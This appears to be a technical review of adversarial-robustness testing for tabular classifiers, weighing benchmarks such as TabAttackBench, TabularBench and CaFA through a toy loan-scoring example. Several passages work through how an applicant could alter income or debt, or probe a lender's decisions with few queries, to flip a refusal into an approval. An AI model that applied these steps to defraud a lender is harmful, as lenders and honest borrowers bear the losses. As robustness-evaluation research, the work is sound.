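The lender can expect the model to get about 1.9% of applications wrong. The unweighted average of the four cell error rates is higher, at 7.1%, because it gives the rare borderline cells as much weight as the common ones. An untargeted test that let an attacker move a row anywhere within its cell would have a 100% success rate, because every cell contains some misclassified inputs.

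Suppose a second lender uses the same model but attracts more borderline applicants, so that the shares are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Its error rate is about 6.5%, but the attack success rate is still 100%.

Weighting can raise or lower the estimated error. In one experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the inputs had two features and the errors lay mostly where data was dense. Weighting raised the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it lowered the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%.

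A model that refuses everyone gets no credit here for being impossible to flip, because Zhao and colleagues measure errors against the true class.

Applying the method to real credit data would be hard. It requires each cell to contain only one true class, an assumption that comes from image datasets, where examples of different classes are well separated. Two applicants with identical rows may have different outcomes, so some cells would have no single correct answer. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features, and the accuracy of the estimate is limited by the data on who applies. But counting adversarial examples doesn't solve these problems in estimating the failure rate.

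### Two systems, with and without an attacker

An operational profile describes ordinary use fairly well, but attackers choose inputs because the system fails on them. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* leaves out malicious attackers because their behaviour is hard to predict with a probability distribution. The third premise might therefore be more plausible when someone is attacking the system.

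A hypothetical system C errs at random on 1% of rows, and altering a row never changes its answer. A second system, D, never errs on an unaltered row, but an attacker can flip its answer on 90% of rows. An untargeted test of the correctly classified rows gives an attack success rate of 0% for C and 90% for D.

Without an attacker, D is the more reliable system, since it never fails. With attackers, the result depends on how many there are. Suppose each system receives 100,000 applications a year, the altered ones are a random selection, and every attacker finds a successful change if there is one:

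| Altered applications | Wrong decisions by C | Wrong decisions by D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 450 |
| 1,111 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 |

D is better as long as fewer than about one application in 90 comes from an attacker. If only half of the attempts that could succeed actually do, the break-even point rises to about one in 45. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first try, even when they knew every component of the system. They also argue that most real attackers cannot make the small, precise changes that researchers study, and have no reason to limit themselves to small changes. Their experiments mostly used vision systems. A loan applicant can type in any number, so the argument that attackers cannot make precise changes is weaker for tables, but they seem to have just as little reason to keep their changes small.

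It also matters who attacks. If 20,000 of the 100,000 applicants would default, and a tenth of these alter their applications, D receives 2,000 altered rows. The 90% rate doesn't determine how many of these D will wrongly approve. An attacker can flip 90,000 rows, of which at most 80,000 belong to repayers, so between half and all of the defaulters' rows are vulnerable. If the attackers are typical defaulters, D will wrongly approve between about 1,000 and 2,000 of them, which is one to two times as many errors as C makes.

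A cautious lender that has never seen an attack might still prefer C. Someone could publish a method for fooling D, and the number of attackers could rise from none to thousands within days. D's good record would then not predict its future errors, while C would still make about 1,000 errors a year.

Part of the third premise holds up. If the test rows resemble real applications and the search misses nothing, attackers who stay within the perturbation set can make D fail on at most 90% of applications and C on at most 1%. But D's actual failure rate could be anywhere between 0% and 90%, and narrowing that range requires knowing something about the attackers.

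### What remains of the first reason

TabAttackBench is still right, because it claims only that any incorrect prediction *can* undermine reliability. Which errors matter depends on how the system is used and who attacks it. A tester therefore has good reason to look for errors in every direction, especially before knowing the system's use or its likely attackers.

That is a reason to search for all errors, but it isn't enough to justify counting them equally. An error that could be serious in some system may be rare or harmless in the one being evaluated.

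## Which altered rows count as attacks

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) altered a real phishing page, which collected passwords for services such as Office 365, until a detector classified it as legitimate. They made its web address one character longer, with one fewer digit, and added an email function to a part of the code that never runs. The altered page looked the same and still worked.

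Few people would dispute that this attack succeeded. The researchers built the altered page, so it can exist. It is still a phishing page, so the detector's new classification is wrong. Visitors also wouldn't notice the change.

Testers usually have only the altered row of numbers and don't build a real example of what it describes. They therefore can't be sure whether the row is possible, whether its true class is still the same, or whether a person who checked it would object.

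### Whether the row could exist

Simonetto and colleagues wrote constraints of four kinds for the datasets in TabularBench:

| Constraint | Example from TabularBench |
|---|---|
| Type | The number of "&" signs in a web address is a whole number |
| Range | Values in a loan application stay between the lowest and highest in the training data |
| Fixed features | An applicant cannot change the 19 features that Lending Club controls |
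| Relations | The host name is no longer than the whole web address |

Some rules let a value change in only one direction. In the botnet data, an attacker can increase the number of network connections but not reduce it. Other rules are conditional. For example, an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. If an altered row breaks any rule, Simonetto and colleagues restore the original row and count the attack as a failure.

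Range rules alone exclude very little. The raw Lending Club data include an income of 8.7 million dollars, so almost any false income would be within range. Relations between features are more useful, but they are harder to find because someone has to know them already.

Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 44 considered feasibility in some way. Types and ranges were enforced in 38 studies, fixed features in 33 and relations between features in 28, but only 13 studies enforced all three. The review also cites a finding by Stoian and colleagues that up to 99% of the rows from generative models broke the constraints, although some researchers hope that such models will learn the relations without explicit rules.

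### Learning the rules from data

CaFA finds relations automatically. It first mines the training data for denial constraints, which are combinations of facts that cannot all hold for a pair of rows. In loan data, one such constraint could be:

not (amount > amount′ and term = term′ and rate = rate′ and instalment < instalment′)

If two loans have the same term and interest rate, the larger loan can't have the smaller monthly instalment. Suppose a borrower in the training data pays $323 a month on a $10,000 loan over 36 months at 10%. An altered row with a $12,000 loan, the same term and rate, and a $300 instalment would break this rule.

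The mining algorithm allows exceptions of up to 1%, so a few malformed rows don't make it discard a good rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues then rank the rules by measures such as brevity and support in the data, and keep the top 5,000.

CaFA then alters the row with TabPGD, which adapts projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image research that repeatedly moves an input a short way in the direction that increases the model's error. TabPGD scales each step to the feature's range, rounds integer features to whole numbers and switches categorical features directly from one category to another. Numerical features can move by at most a thirtieth of their range. An optional extension reruns the attack and freezes the least useful feature each time, to change fewer features.

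Finally, if the row breaks any of the mined rules, CaFA uses a logic solver to look for new values for some of the features, starting with those the rules restrict least. CaFA lets the solver change as few features as possible, and never more than half. This repair can make the attack fail, because the model may classify the repaired row correctly.

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on 10,000 web pages, some of them phishing pages, 45,000 customers from a bank's marketing campaign, and 32,500 people from the Adult dataset, where the model predicts whether someone has a high income. The results for ordinary neural networks, without the optional extension, were:

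| Dataset | PGD: wrong prediction | PGD: wrong and feasible | CaFA: wrong prediction | CaFA: wrong and feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100% | 0.3% | 78.5% | 67.0% |
| Bank | 100% | 4.9% | 54.5% | 28.4% |
| Adult | 100% | 3.5% | 72.6% | 32.5% |

PGD could change rows by practically any amount, which helps explain why it always fooled the model, but hardly any of the rows it produced satisfied the mined rules. On the phishing data, CaFA's repair step raised the share of rows that were both misclassified and feasible from 19.3% to 67.0%, even though it lowered the share that were misclassified from 99.8% to 78.5%.

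These are shares of all test rows, apparently including the 5% to 14% that the models got wrong without an attack, so they are not directly comparable with success rates that exclude such rows.

"Feasible" here means only that a row satisfies the mined rules. In the test data, 11.7% of the real bank customers broke at least one rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues also created impossible rows by breaking known facts about the data. For example, a customer whom the bank did not contact in an earlier campaign cannot have a recorded outcome from it. The rules caught 75.1% of these impossible rows. A far larger set of rules caught all of them, but it also rejected about 86% of the real customers.

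The choice of rules greatly affects the result. For the same model, CaFA's success rate on the bank data was about 78% with a much weaker set of rules and about 30% with the set that best balanced the two kinds of mistake.

A better check, where possible, is to build the object that the altered row describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this with 11 real phishing pages and converted up to about 55% of the altered rows into pages that evaded the detector. Using the mined rules worked no better than merely keeping the number of changed features low, because the rules had missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links. For a loan, the equivalent check would be to fill in the application and produce the documents that go with it.

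### Attacks that ignore the constraints

Constraints leave an attacker with fewer options, so one might expect them to make models look more robust. With a perfect search and no check on feasibility, they would. But Simonetto and colleagues attacked their models both with and without regard to the constraints, using a combined attack called CAA for the constrained version, and often found the opposite. The table gives the share of phishing addresses that five detectors with standard training still caught:

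| Model | No attack | Attack ignores constraints | Attack respects constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

RLN and TabTransformer look the most robust when the attack ignores the constraints, but are the least robust when it respects them. This is probably because the scoring counts an impossible row as a failed attack. An attack that ignores the constraints can therefore fool a model almost every time and still have a success rate near zero, much as PGD did on the phishing data in the CaFA experiments.

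On the credit data, TabTransformer caught 69.5% of defaulters both before and after the unconstrained attack. Under the constrained attack, it caught 7.9%.

The appendix to TabularBench gives correlations across models between robust accuracy under unconstrained attacks and under constrained ones. With standard training, they were 0.15 for credit, 0.22 for botnets, 0.46 for phishing and 0.62 for intensive care. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that there is no relation. That seems right for credit and botnets but too strong for phishing and intensive care, where correlations of this size would rarely arise by chance. Even for intensive care, the unconstrained results account for less than 40% of the variation in the constrained ones.

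Adversarial training, in which the model also learns from altered rows, raised the correlation to 0.76 for credit and 0.91 for intensive care. On the credit dataset, however, the unconstrained attack left every model's accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of its starting value. The tester would have learned practically the same from clean accuracy on defaulters, which also had a correlation of 0.76 with constrained robustness.

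An evaluation that ignores constraints during its search overstates the risk if it counts impossible rows as attacks. If it discards those rows afterward, it can understate the risk by missing feasible rows that a better search would have found.

### Whether the true class is still the same

Nobody has observed the true class of an altered row, so testers give it the original row's class. This is reasonable for the phishing page, which steals passwords regardless of how long its address is, but less so for a loan.

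Take applicant P, who has an income of 0.4 and a debt of 0.5 and would default. If the income in the application rises to 0.5, the score rises from −0.3 to 0 and the lender approves. Whether the approval is a mistake depends on how the income changed:

| What P does | Income in the application | Outcome of the loan | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents extra income | 0.5 | P defaults | Wrong |
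| Gets a better-paid job and can now afford the loan | 0.5 | P repays | Correct |
| Gets a better-paid job but spends the extra money | 0.5 | P defaults | Wrong |

The lender sees the same row each time. Strategic classification is the study of how people change their features to get a better decision. Researchers in this field distinguish gaming, which raises the score without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict, from improvement, which changes both.

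An applicant can game the model without lying. P could borrow from a relative to pay off part of a credit card just before applying. P's credit file would accurately show debt falling from 0.5 to 0.4, and the score would rise to 0.1, but P would owe as much as before. Whether a change counts as gaming depends on whether it makes repayment more likely. For example, a model might give extra points to applicants with a landline because people with landlines have tended to repay, but installing one doesn't make an applicant more likely to repay.

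When a change could be an improvement, the usual success condition, f(x̃) ≠ y, should become f(x̃) ≠ ỹ, where ỹ is the true class after the change. If P gets a better job and can now repay, approving P meets the first condition but not the second, because the approval is correct. A model that still refused P would be wrong, but would look more robust under the usual condition.

People's circumstances can also get worse. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, but refusing the loan would probably be right.

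A medical case in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* is more extreme. The original patient was 23, had a glucose reading of 74 and a body mass index of 29.7, and did not have diabetes. The attack changed the age to 41.7, the glucose reading to 199 and the body mass index to 67.1, and the model predicted diabetes. The study gives 200 as the glucose level that indicates diabetes. If someone falsified the record, the patient is still healthy and the prediction is wrong, but many doctors would suspect diabetes in an actual patient with the new values.

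Only six of the 53 studies reviewed by Dyrmishi and colleagues considered whether an alteration preserved the true class. In one of the six, Sheatsley and colleagues restrict each feature to values that occur among rows of the same class. This safeguard is weak when the classes overlap. If some defaulters have an income of 0.5, the rule allows P's income to rise to 0.5 even if the extra money would let P repay.

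Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement, arguing, according to Dyrmishi and colleagues, that a threat is real whenever the attacker reaches the goal with a feasible row, even if the true class changes. This makes sense for card fraud, where a thief who lowers the amount of a payment is still using a stolen card. It is less convincing for loans, because an applicant who can now repay gets the loan but is also a good customer for the lender.

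This problem particularly affects untargeted tests, because they also alter good borrowers' rows until the model refuses them. Unless a rival or saboteur has tampered with the application, the obvious explanation for a worse row is that the applicant's finances are worse or that the applicant wants a larger loan, so the refusal may be correct.

### Whether anyone would object

In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Zhipeng He and co-authors list seven properties of an alteration that people would not notice:

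| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Proximity | The altered row is close to the original |
| Sparsity | Few features change |
| Deviation | The altered row fits the distribution of the data |
| Sensitivity | Features that vary little in the data change little |
| Immutability | Features such as age, sex and race stay the same |
| Feasibility | Values stay within a realistic range |
| Feature interdependency | Related features remain consistent |

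Immutability, feasibility and interdependency largely concern whether the altered row could exist, and the researchers assessed them with domain knowledge and examples. In one example, an attack on a model that predicts reoffending changed an 80-year-old man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38. His age group still read "Greater than 45", a contradiction that anyone looking at the row would notice.

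Another attack changed the race of 10% of the people in the Adult data and the marital status of 17%. Three other attacks changed neither, but only because they could not alter the one-hot columns.

The researchers calculated the other four properties. Proximity uses distances such as L2 and L-infinity, and sparsity is the number of changed features. The formulas for deviation and sensitivity are

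deviation = √( (x̃ − x) V⁻¹ (x̃ − x)ᵀ )

sensitivity = Σⱼ |x̃ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ

where V holds the variances and covariances of the features and sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j. Deviation is meant to catch rows that don't fit the data, but the formula measures the distance from the original row, not from the bulk of the data. So all four measures compare the altered row with the original.

A loan officer usually has no original to compare. If P invents some income before applying, the officer sees only the false application. That application could be far from the true one by all four measures and still look ordinary, because many honest applicants have similar rows. It could also be close to the true one and fail immediately, because the income doesn't match P's payslip. A more relevant measure, which Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute to Pandey and colleagues, is the distance from the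 altered row to the nearest row in the training data, but this wouldn't reveal a mismatch with a payslip either.

The features may also be the wrong basis for judging plausibility. Gressel and colleagues, whose argument appears in the same review, would instead judge the original object from which the features come. The altered phishing page supports their view. One of its features changed from "false" to "true", the largest change that feature allows, but the visitor saw the same page.

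Simonetto and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility against human judgement or compared them with one another. They used L2 distance because it was well established. The evaluation by Zhipeng He and co-authors also didn't include human reviewers. Without data on human judgement, a tester cannot know what value of any measure would make a loan officer suspicious.

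### The German Credit row

The example that He and colleagues use in TabAttackBench shows how much depends on the story behind an altered row. The monthly repayments below ignore interest:

| | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Term in months | 24 | 31.3 |
| Amount in marks | 2,384 | 4,606 |
| Age | 64 | 58.6 |
| Monthly repayment in marks | 99 | 147 |
| Prediction | No default | Default |

The altered row could not occur in the dataset, which records months and years as whole numbers. Rounding would give a term of 31 months and an age of 59, but the tester would then have to run the model again, because the prediction might change back. Any other feature that depends on the monthly repayment would also need adjusting. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, which He and Ouyang also co-wrote, says that an attack should not change certain features, including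 age.

If the applicant really does ask for the larger loan, the monthly repayment rises by 48%. The dataset records that this person repaid 2,384 marks, but not whether they would have repaid 4,606. The prediction of default may then be right, and a model that ignored the larger repayment would be a poor one. The applicant also has no obvious reason to give a false age that contributes to a refusal.

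A tester could separate the two kinds of change by altering only the age. This applicant is 64, so entering any other age would be false and would not affect whether the loan goes bad. If the false age alone flipped the prediction, the model would have made a clear mistake.

The row makes more sense as tampering by someone other than the applicant. If the applicant still wants 2,384 marks over 24 months and a rival has edited the file, the true class is unchanged and the refusal is an error. The rival can falsify anything the lender doesn't verify, which may include the applicant's age. An officer who saw only the rounded row would probably find nothing odd about a 59-year-old who wants 4,606 marks. Since the lender refuses the loan, no contract would show the wrong amount, and the tampering might come to light only if the applicant complained.

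The German Credit row could be a real attack if rounding its values to whole numbers didn't change the prediction. But the attacker would have to be able to edit another person's application and want the lender to refuse it.

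## What untargeted attacks cost to compute and what they leave out

The other reason He and colleagues give for counting any wrong class is that untargeted attacks take less computation than attacks that must force one specific outcome. The difference depends on the attack and the number of classes. TabAttackBench's datasets have only two classes, so there is no difference for them.

### Five attacks on the loan scorer

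All five attacks in TabAttackBench use gradients. A model's loss is a number that grows as its prediction gets worse, and the gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with each feature. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which produces the prediction, and a backward pass, which traces the loss back to the features. Repeating these two passes accounts for nearly all the computation in these attacks.

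For P, the applicant who would default, the gradient of the usual loss is about 1.28 for income and −1.70 for debt. The prediction therefore gets worse if income rises or debt falls. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) keeps only the signs and moves every feature by the full budget:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

This is the best corner of the L-infinity set for P, so FGSM succeeds at 0.043, the smallest budget found earlier. For Q, who will repay, both signs reverse, and the lender refuses Q once ε is just over 0.057.

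The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one. If a step would leave the perturbation set, BIM moves the row back to the edge. On the toy scorer, the gradient's signs never change, so ten steps of ε/10 end at the same point as FGSM. On a neural network, the best direction can change along the way, and the extra gradients help BIM follow it.

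Projected gradient descent (PGD), as TabAttackBench uses it, is BIM with a random starting point inside the perturbation set. The random start can keep PGD from getting stuck, but it can also weaken the attack if the steps are too short. Ten steps of ε/10 can move a feature by only ε, half the width of the set, so if PGD starts at the worst corner for P, it ends back at P's original application. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM always gets P approved, but only about 41% of PGD's random starts do.

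DeepFool has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest L2 change that alters the class. It treats the model as linear near the row, moves the row to the nearest point on the boundary between classes, and repeats this until the class changes. The toy scorer really is linear, so one step is enough:

change = −score × (3, −4) / (3² + 4²)

For P, this adds 0.036 to income and subtracts 0.048 from debt. DeepFool then lengthens the step by 2% to make sure the row crosses the boundary. The table leaves out this extra 2%.

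| Attack | Change in income | Change in debt | L-infinity size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on P | +0.043 | −0.043 | 0.043 | 0.061 |
| DeepFool on P | +0.036 | −0.048 | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| FGSM on Q | −0.057 | +0.057 | 0.057 | 0.081 |
| DeepFool on Q | −0.048 | +0.064 | 0.064 | 0.080 |

The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) also looks for a small change, by minimising

size of the change + c × (the true class's remaining lead over the best wrong class)

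The lead counts as zero once the true class no longer leads. P's lead starts at 0.3, and each unit of L2 distance can reduce it by at most 5. Moving is therefore worthwhile only if 5c is greater than 1, or c is above 0.2. TabAttackBench starts with c at 0.001, which would leave P's application unchanged, so C&W has to try larger values until the attack works.

The preprint by He and colleagues gives enough of the settings to count the gradients per row:

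| Attack | Setting | Gradients per row |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 1 |
| BIM | 10 steps | 10 |
| PGD | 10 steps | 10 |
| DeepFool | At most 50 steps | Up to 50 |
| C&W | 10 values of c, 10 steps each | Up to 100 |

The DeepFool figure assumes two classes and one gradient per step, taken of the difference between the two classes' outputs. The largest dataset, Higgs, has 200,000 test rows, so C&W may require 20 million gradients for each model. All five attacks are untargeted, but the most demanding takes up to a hundred times as much computation as the least demanding.

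### The price of choosing a class

A targeted version of FGSM lowers the loss for the chosen class t instead of raising it for the true class:

x̃ = x − ε × sign(gradient of the loss for class t)

This still takes one forward and one backward pass. For P and the target "repay", it also makes the same change as before. The same substitution works in BIM and PGD, where ten targeted steps require ten gradient computations.

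The cost rises only if the tester wants to try every wrong class in turn. With K classes there are K − 1 wrong ones, so T steps towards each of them cost (K − 1) × T gradients. For BIM's ten steps:

| Classes | One untargeted run | One targeted run | A run for every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 9,990 |

For a lender with four risk grades, using one untargeted run instead of three targeted runs would cut the gradients computed per row from 30 to 10. But even 30 is fewer than C&W can use on a row in TabAttackBench. The efficiency argument for untargeted attacks is much stronger for image classifiers with 1,000 classes.

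A targeted search may also take longer to succeed. When the lender had three grades, P could reach medium risk with a budget of 0.043 but needed 0.114 to reach low risk. An attack that stops at its first success could therefore finish sooner if any wrong grade counts as success. This might be part of what He and colleagues mean by extra complexity, but again the difference requires at least three classes.

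For some attacks, the untargeted version takes more computation than the targeted one. Croce and Hein (2020) discuss FAB in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Like DeepFool, FAB looks for the nearest boundary. Untargeted FAB compares the boundaries with all the wrong classes at every step, so its time and memory use grow with the number of classes, K. Croce and Hein chose targeted FAB, which considers only one boundary, because the untargeted version was impractical for image datasets with many classes.

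With two classes, a tester who cares about only one kind of error can even save computation by attacking only the relevant class. Models A and B in the earlier example each classified 700 repayers and 140 defaulters correctly. Attacking all 840 rows with BIM takes 8,400 gradients, whereas attacking only the defaulters takes 1,400. A tester who wants both directions can get them from one untargeted run, and counting the successes separately for repayers and defaulters takes almost no extra computation. Saving computation is therefore no reason to report only the pooled rate.

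### Errors that one run can miss

With three or more classes, an untargeted attack can follow the wrong class that looks closest at first and miss another that it could have reached. Suppose the lender's model computes a separate output for each of three risk grades and picks the highest. Applicant V's true grade is medium, and the attacker can change only V's reported debt, by at most 0.05:

| Change in debt | High output minus medium | Low output minus medium | Predicted grade |
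|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −11 | −1 | Medium |
| 0 | −5 | −2 | Medium |
| +0.05 | +1 | −3 | High |

At V's original debt, low is the closer of the two wrong grades. Untargeted FGSM and BIM both reduce the debt, and the model still predicts medium when they reach the limit, so the tester would record V as robust. An attack targeted at "high" increases the debt and succeeds. A tester who tries both wrong grades would therefore find the error, using twice the computation.

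Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed doing this systematically with MultiTargeted, a method that runs PGD several times and aims at a different wrong class each time. In a million trials on random linear models with three classes, ordinary PGD with two random starts found an error 96.16% of the time when one existed, and MultiTargeted with two starts always found one. When only one wrong class could be reached, as in V's case, ordinary PGD's rate fell to 92.39%.

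They also proved that K − 1 starts are enough for MultiTargeted to find the best attack if the model is linear and the perturbation set is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. The usual L-infinity and L2 sets are convex. The proof therefore applies to logistic regression on numerical features, but it applies to neural networks only where they behave linearly near the row.

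The gains were smaller on real image classifiers. Gowal and colleagues gave MultiTargeted and ordinary PGD the same number of gradients, 180,000 per image on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. MultiTargeted lowered measured robust accuracy from PGD's 44.51% to 44.05% on one model and from 53.70% to 53.07% on another. On MNIST's handwritten digits, PGD was slightly stronger, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST model's irregular behaviour near the data, which made many random starts more useful than choosing targets.

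Croce and Hein found larger differences when they compared targeted and untargeted versions of their own improved PGD. The targeted version found more errors in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. But the targeted attack tried nine classes while the untargeted one had five random starts, so it used nearly twice as many steps, which may explain some of its advantage. On MNIST, the untargeted version was better for six of nine models.

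These results led Croce and Hein to combine both kinds of attack in AutoAttack. It runs four attacks: an untargeted version of their PGD, a targeted version, targeted FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The two targeted attacks each try nine classes. A row counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In 2020, robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack was more than ten percentage points below the published figure for 13 of 49 models.

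AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main benchmark for robust image classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AutoAttack as its primary measure and adds PGD with 20 and 100 steps to check that the search ran long enough.

Researchers sometimes run a reduced version of AutoAttack to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports tests with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the test images and without FAB. Even the full version tries only nine wrong classes when there are hundreds, a limit that *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) attributes to the computation required. MALT chooses its targets more carefully, and on ImageNet it found everything AutoAttack found, and more, in a fifth of the time. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes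 another method that used only 100 untargeted iterations and came close to the results AutoAttack gets with 4,900. A good untargeted attack can therefore be strong while using little computation, but a tester has to check its strength against a more thorough search.

This work on choosing targets doesn't matter for TabAttackBench's two-class data. AutoAttack's targeted loss uses the four highest class outputs, so it can't run on a two-class model without changes. Attacks on two-class models can still miss errors because the search can fail.

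### When a larger budget finds fewer errors

He et al. found that BIM attacks on FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables, can become less successful as the budget grows. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset with 50 numerical features, the success rate was 100% at a moderate budget but dropped to about 40% as the budget grew. On the BreastCancer data, it fell from about 35% to nearly 0% at the largest budget.

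On MiniBooNE, BIM found an error for every row at the smaller budget but missed about 60% of them at the larger one. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one allows, so the model cannot have become harder to fool, and a perfect search would still have found an error for every row.

On BreastCancer, the attack's success rate is near zero even at the largest budget, 1. The features run from 0 to 1, so this budget lets the attacker replace a row with practically any other. The attacker could succeed every time, without computing gradients, by copying a row that the model assigns to the other class. The near-zero rate therefore doesn't measure the model's robustness.

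He and colleagues blame the step size. A large step can carry the row past the region where the model errs, and the gradient at the new point may be little help in getting back. When they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 20, the success rate stayed high at large budgets.

The paper's methods section gives a step size of ε/10, but its discussion gives 0.2. If 0.2 means a fifth of the budget, steps grow with the budget, which fits the paper's explanation. Ten steps could then also cross the whole perturbation set, so PGD would not have the trouble it had with P.

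He and colleagues also conclude that FT-Transformer has unusual robustness characteristics. The recovery points more to a badly tuned attack, although the problem did affect this model in particular. The repair doubled BIM's computation to 20 gradients per row, as much as attacking two target classes with the original ten steps. For two-class data, the repair seems a much better use of computing time than targeting specific classes.

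### A fast attack followed by a slow one

One way to limit the compute a thorough search takes is to run it only on the rows that a faster attack fails to flip. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, designed CAA, the attack used in TabularBench, this way. It first runs CAPGD, a gradient attack, and then runs MOEVA, a genetic search, on the rows that CAPGD fails to flip.

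CAPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size using a rule from Croce and Hein. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. Each update keeps some of the previous step's direction. CAPGD runs ten iterations from the original row and ten from a random one, and it repairs altered rows that break certain feasibility constraints.

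CAPGD's adjustable steps reduced the robust accuracy of a TabNet model for intensive-care data from 42.3% to 10.2%.

MOEVA needs no gradients. It keeps a population of altered versions of a row, combines and mutates them to make new ones, and selects the better ones for the next generation. The standard setting is 100 generations with 100 new versions in each, so MOEVA tries about 10,000 altered rows for every original. It is slow, but it can find errors that CAPGD cannot reach by following the gradient.

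Simonetto and colleagues compared the attacks on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. Here are some of the results:

| Data and model | Robust accuracy: CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1 | 75 | 17 |
| Credit, RLN | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| Credit, VIME | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1 | 49 | 13 |
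| Intensive care, TabNet | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5 | 77 | 25 |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7 | 157 | 182 |

On the credit data, CAPGD flips RLN's prediction for almost every row within a second, and CAA takes a fifth of MOEVA's time. On the botnet data, CAPGD finds no errors, so CAA is slightly slower than MOEVA alone. A tester who had used only CAPGD there would have reported 96.1% robust accuracy for a model that MOEVA could always fool.

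CAA benefits from both of its components. Across all the experiments, CAPGD flipped 477 rows that the other attacks in the comparison could not, and MOEVA flipped 953 such rows. CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. In the other, an older search attack called BF* did better by 0.6 percentage points but took more than three times as long.

CAA can still stop too early. Simonetto and colleagues reran it on the botnet data with different numbers of MOEVA generations:

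| Model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN looks almost as robust as STG after the standard 100 generations of search, but it has no robustness left after 1,000. The longer search presumably takes about 15 minutes instead of a minute and a half, which is practical for a lender testing one model. STG's result is much better evidence of robustness than RLN's original 94%, though some other attack might still break STG.

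Later work on tabular models refers back to CAA. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) cites it as the attack proposed for evaluating robustness on tabular data, and reports that TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two large pretrained models for tables, are also easy to fool.

CAA is formally untargeted, but Simonetto and colleagues run it only on the critical class of two-class data. Every successful attack on the credit data therefore makes the model classify a defaulter as a repayer, and getting this more specific result takes no extra computation.

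### Paying in queries

A black-box attacker cannot compute gradients directly, so the natural measure of effort is the number of queries, even if a real lender would not allow that many. Dyrmishi and colleagues distinguish attacks guided by the target model's outputs, attacks that use a substitute model, and hybrids of the two.

If the lender reveals the score, an attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one feature at a time. P's application scores −0.30. Adding 0.01 to income gives −0.27, and adding 0.01 to debt instead gives −0.34. Because the toy scorer is linear, these three queries are enough to work out its weights, 3 and −4.

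A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the attacker has to estimate it again at every step. The Adult data have 105 columns after one-hot encoding, so one gradient takes 106 queries and ten steps take 1,060. An attacker with full access to the model gets all 105 values from a single backward pass. He and colleagues note in their preprint that ZOO, an early attack that estimates gradients this way, takes a lot of computation because it needs so many queries.

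Often the attacker sees only the decision. It then helps to start from a row that already gets the desired answer and move back towards the original. If P knows that the lender approved Q, P can try applications between the two:

| Position between P and Q | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.450 | 0.450 | Approved |
| A quarter of the way | 0.425 | 0.475 | Refused |
| Three eighths | 0.4375 | 0.4625 | Refused |
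| Seven sixteenths | 0.44375 | 0.45625 | Approved |

After four queries, P has a successful application that changes each feature by about 0.044, close to the minimum of 0.043. P gets this close because the line to Q happens to run in the best direction for an L-infinity budget. With more features, the attacker also has to search for a good direction and uses most of the queries on that search.

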